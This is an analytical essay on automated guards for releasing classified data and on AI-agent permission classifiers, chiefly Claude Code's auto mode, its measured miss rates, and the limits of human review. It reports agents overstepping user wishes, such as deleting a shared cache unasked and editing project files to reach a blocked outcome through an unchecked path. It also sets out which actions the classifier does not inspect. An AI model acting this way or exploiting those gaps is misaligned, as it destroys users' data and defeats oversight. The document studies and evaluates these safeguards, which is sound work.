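In 1981 MITRE was designing two guards that would stop classified material without an operator. RAP GUARD was for NASA's space shuttle planning system, and KAIS GUARD was for the Korean Air Intelligence System. Each would sit between one terminal and one host computer.

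Both designs relied on information about what the user was doing. According to Landwehr, the guard would check whether the user's last command was an editing command, which has a stereotyped response, or a database query, which might return significant information. A program can compare a stereotyped response with the expected one, but it is much harder for a program to determine whether the answer to a query reveals something it shouldn't. Landwehr listed both guards as plans, so he had no results to report.

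Rules work best on data with a fixed form. Suppose a Secret network has to send fuel orders to an unclassified supplier, and each order contains a depot code from a list of 12, a quantity of up to 50,000 litres and a date within the next 30 days. Someone with the necessary authority can decide in advance that no such order is classified. The guard then releases every order that fits the form and stops everything else. This doesn't require understanding the contents, and the checks don't become less thorough with repetition.

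Rules can also change data. Landwehr describes a "message flow modulator" from the University of Texas, which filtered out some messages and transformed the rest before passing them on. Such a guard could round an aircraft's position to the nearest 100 kilometres. The modulator's designers proved mathematically that the program had certain properties, which nobody can do for a human reviewer.

Even a simple form can leak information, however. A malicious program could encode text in the fuel quantities, as it could in SIGMA's message numbers, and 100 orders could carry nearly 200 characters. Hundreds of genuine orders might also reveal that a force was preparing to move, even if each order was harmless on its own. Whoever writes the rule has to consider both risks, and an error in the rule affects every item it releases.

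This approach is hard to apply to free text on a system-high network, because any paragraph may contain Secret material in words that no list of forbidden terms includes. The guard could instead permit only sentences from an approved list, but that would turn the text back into a form.

That may be a good solution for regular releases. The officer's bus timetable could be sent as a table of routes, times and seat numbers, which a rule can check. A person would only need to read the covering note. The organisation would have to redesign how it writes such documents, but this would remove many routine files from the reviewer's queue.

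### Automated release and declassification today

The US and Australian rules allow for guards without operators, but it can be hard to tell from public documents how much data leaves classified networks with no human approval.

In June 2025, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides networks for the US Defense Department, announced a new link between its unclassified and classified software-development environments. According to Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, staff often had to burn data onto CDs and carry them across before the agency gained approval to use a cross-domain solution from Amazon. Mohseni doesn't mention whether a person still approves each transfer or whether data also moves from the classified side to the unclassified side. If the service mainly carries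 software to the classified side, the chief danger is malicious code, and we can learn little from its approval about automatic downgrading.

Declassification has changed more slowly. In the 2020 report that FAS quotes, the Information Security Oversight Office said agencies were neither using nor testing advanced technologies that could make their decisions more precise.

In 2022, the State Department began a pilot that used machine learning to review old diplomatic cables. It trained a model on reviewers' earlier decisions and compared the model's choices with those of human reviewers. Officials reported very high agreement. But high agreement, like a high approval rate, is not very informative if reviewers release nearly every cable. It would be more useful to know the share of sensitive cables that the model would have released.

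A model that learns from reviewers' decisions can learn their mistakes too. If the agencies that released nuclear secrets in the 1990s had trained a model on their release decisions, it would probably have marked similar files for release. To avoid this, someone has to check the training examples more carefully than the original reviewers did, at least in the categories where a mistake would do the most harm.

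### How auto mode decides

By November 2026, Claude Code's interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, software that interprets free text replaces most permission prompts.

Auto mode applies the allow rules first. The agent can read and search files without further approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those edits later. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

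Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block if in doubt. If it approves the action, the action runs at once.

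If the fast filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than 20 rules, covering matters such as destroying data or sending secrets outside, then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. In the earlier example, the programmer asked the agent to free some space but never mentioned the shared cache, so the classifier should block the deletion.

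The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. These limits prevent the agent from trying variations until one gets through.

The slower stage acts as a second reviewer, but an action can run if either stage approves it, whereas dual review requires both approvals. The second stage therefore reduces false alarms, but it can't stop a dangerous action that the first stage approved, and it may approve one that the first stage rejected.

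### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's first published tests show this trade-off. They used 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
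| Artificial data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and the rates for real actions apply. The two stages together would block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions and 17 of the 20 dangerous ones, letting about three dangerous actions run. The fast filter alone would let only one dangerous action run, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones, which few programmers would tolerate for long.

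The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses in 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, which would mean between two and six missed actions in the example. All 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed could also be harder for a classifier to catch.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misread what the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who was paying attention would probably have caught the mistake, because they knew what they had meant.

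Miss rates were lower in later tests. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands in the August 2026 study, a miss rate of 11%. Paid testers refused only 143 of them. Auto mode's miss rate didn't change as sessions got longer. In separate tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. The attacks in these tests differ from the 52 real cases, so the figures don't show how far the original 17% has fallen.

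The August study also allows a rough test of a person as a second reviewer. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, the miss rate would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%. These testers were clicking through many prompts, and someone who saw fewer might have done better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test.

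### Harder tests for the classifier

Auto mode did far worse in an independent test that focused on unclear instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that had a clear goal but left the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions that followed.

Part of the reason was that 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up task, it often edited the underlying files to the same effect. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. It suggests that the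 miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user writes.

A classifier may also be unable to tell from a command what it will do, just as a user can't tell what `python3 setup.py` will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It records what the command changed, which secrets it read and whether it tried to contact the internet. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the earlier state if it refuses. An approver using Caper therefore judges the command's result, much as a release reviewer sees the file that will be released.

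In a test with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary-looking tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35% to 94% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. One of the six systems was auto mode, tested with a different model as its classifier, so the commercial version might score differently. Caper also can't rehearse actions that need the internet. Its isolated copy has no internet access because restoring a folder can't undo actions such as sending an email.

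Anthropic called the original version of auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and said that switching to it would arguably be a step backwards for someone who actually examined every action. In August 2026, after the better results, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fewer cases for people to review

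If software handles the routine items, people may give the remaining ones more attention. In the example of 10,000 actions, the classifier blocks about 57, of which 17 are dangerous. If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, 29% of the items they saw would be dangerous, instead of 0.2%. At a minute per action, the review would take an hour instead of four weeks.

The formulas for rare violations suggest that an ideal reviewer with d′ = 2, for whom both kinds of error are equally bad, would miss 98% of dangerous actions when 0.2% of all actions are dangerous. The same reviewer would miss only 29% when reviewing just the 57 actions the classifier had blocked, 17 of which are dangerous. But if the reviewer could overrule the classifier, they would wrongly approve about five of those 17, raising total misses from about three to eight. They would also free about 37 of the 40 harmless actions,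 so whether to allow overruling depends on how much worse a dangerous action is than a delay.

Breast screening offers some support for dividing the work. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI software sorted mammograms by risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference could be due to chance. In an interim analysis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

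However, the software also advised the radiologists on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much from having fewer images to read.

People may also lose skills they no longer practise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the easy work and leaves the operator to handle the failures. Handling them requires more skill than before, but the operator no longer gets the routine practice that maintains it. A release reviewer who sees only difficult files might forget what ordinary ones look like.

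Medicine provides some evidence of this. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and changes in patients or workload may have contributed.

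Excessive trust is a separate danger, mainly for items that software has approved. In the example, the classifier misses three of the 20 dangerous actions, and those three never reach a person. The user may also stop looking at the agent's work altogether. The English screening results are more reassuring about items that the classifier refuses, since second readers tended to take a colleague's warning seriously.

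An organisation can keep its reviewers in practice by sending them a random sample of the files its software approved, along with the files the software refused and some planted violations. The sample would also show what the software misses. Both benefits depend on reviewers not knowing which files the software approved.

### Whether human oversight has to be shown to work

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that governments should not rely on human oversight until someone has shown that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that assign a person to check an algorithm's decisions. He concluded that people are generally unable to do the checking these policies require. In his view, the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and blame the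 person checking them when something goes wrong.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that evidence. He was writing about algorithms that advise or replace officials, such as those that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. But the argument applies equally well to an organisation that relies on a reviewer to stop leaks, which should have to measure how many violations the reviewer misses, just as it has to test its filters.

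One reply is that a human approver does more than catch errors. A named person, unlike a filter, can explain a decision and be punished by a court for a deliberate leak. Requiring a second person's approval also means that a spy needs an accomplice or has to deceive someone. A reviewer who misses most accidental violations may still deter people from leaking secrets on purpose. And some releases legally require a decision by an official with the authority to declassify.

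This is a good reason to keep a name on each release, but accountability can't make up for a check that nobody could perform properly. If a reviewer has four minutes for a file that needs 85, prosecuting the reviewer after a leak doesn't fix the cause. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

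Responsibility could instead fall partly on the people who control the reviewers' working conditions. The official who authorises a guard could also have to sign for its staffing, its filters and its reviewers' measured miss rate. Reviewers would still answer for deliberate leaks and for approving files without reading them. If the organisation had never measured the miss rate, the official would have to accept the risk without counting human review as a proven safeguard.
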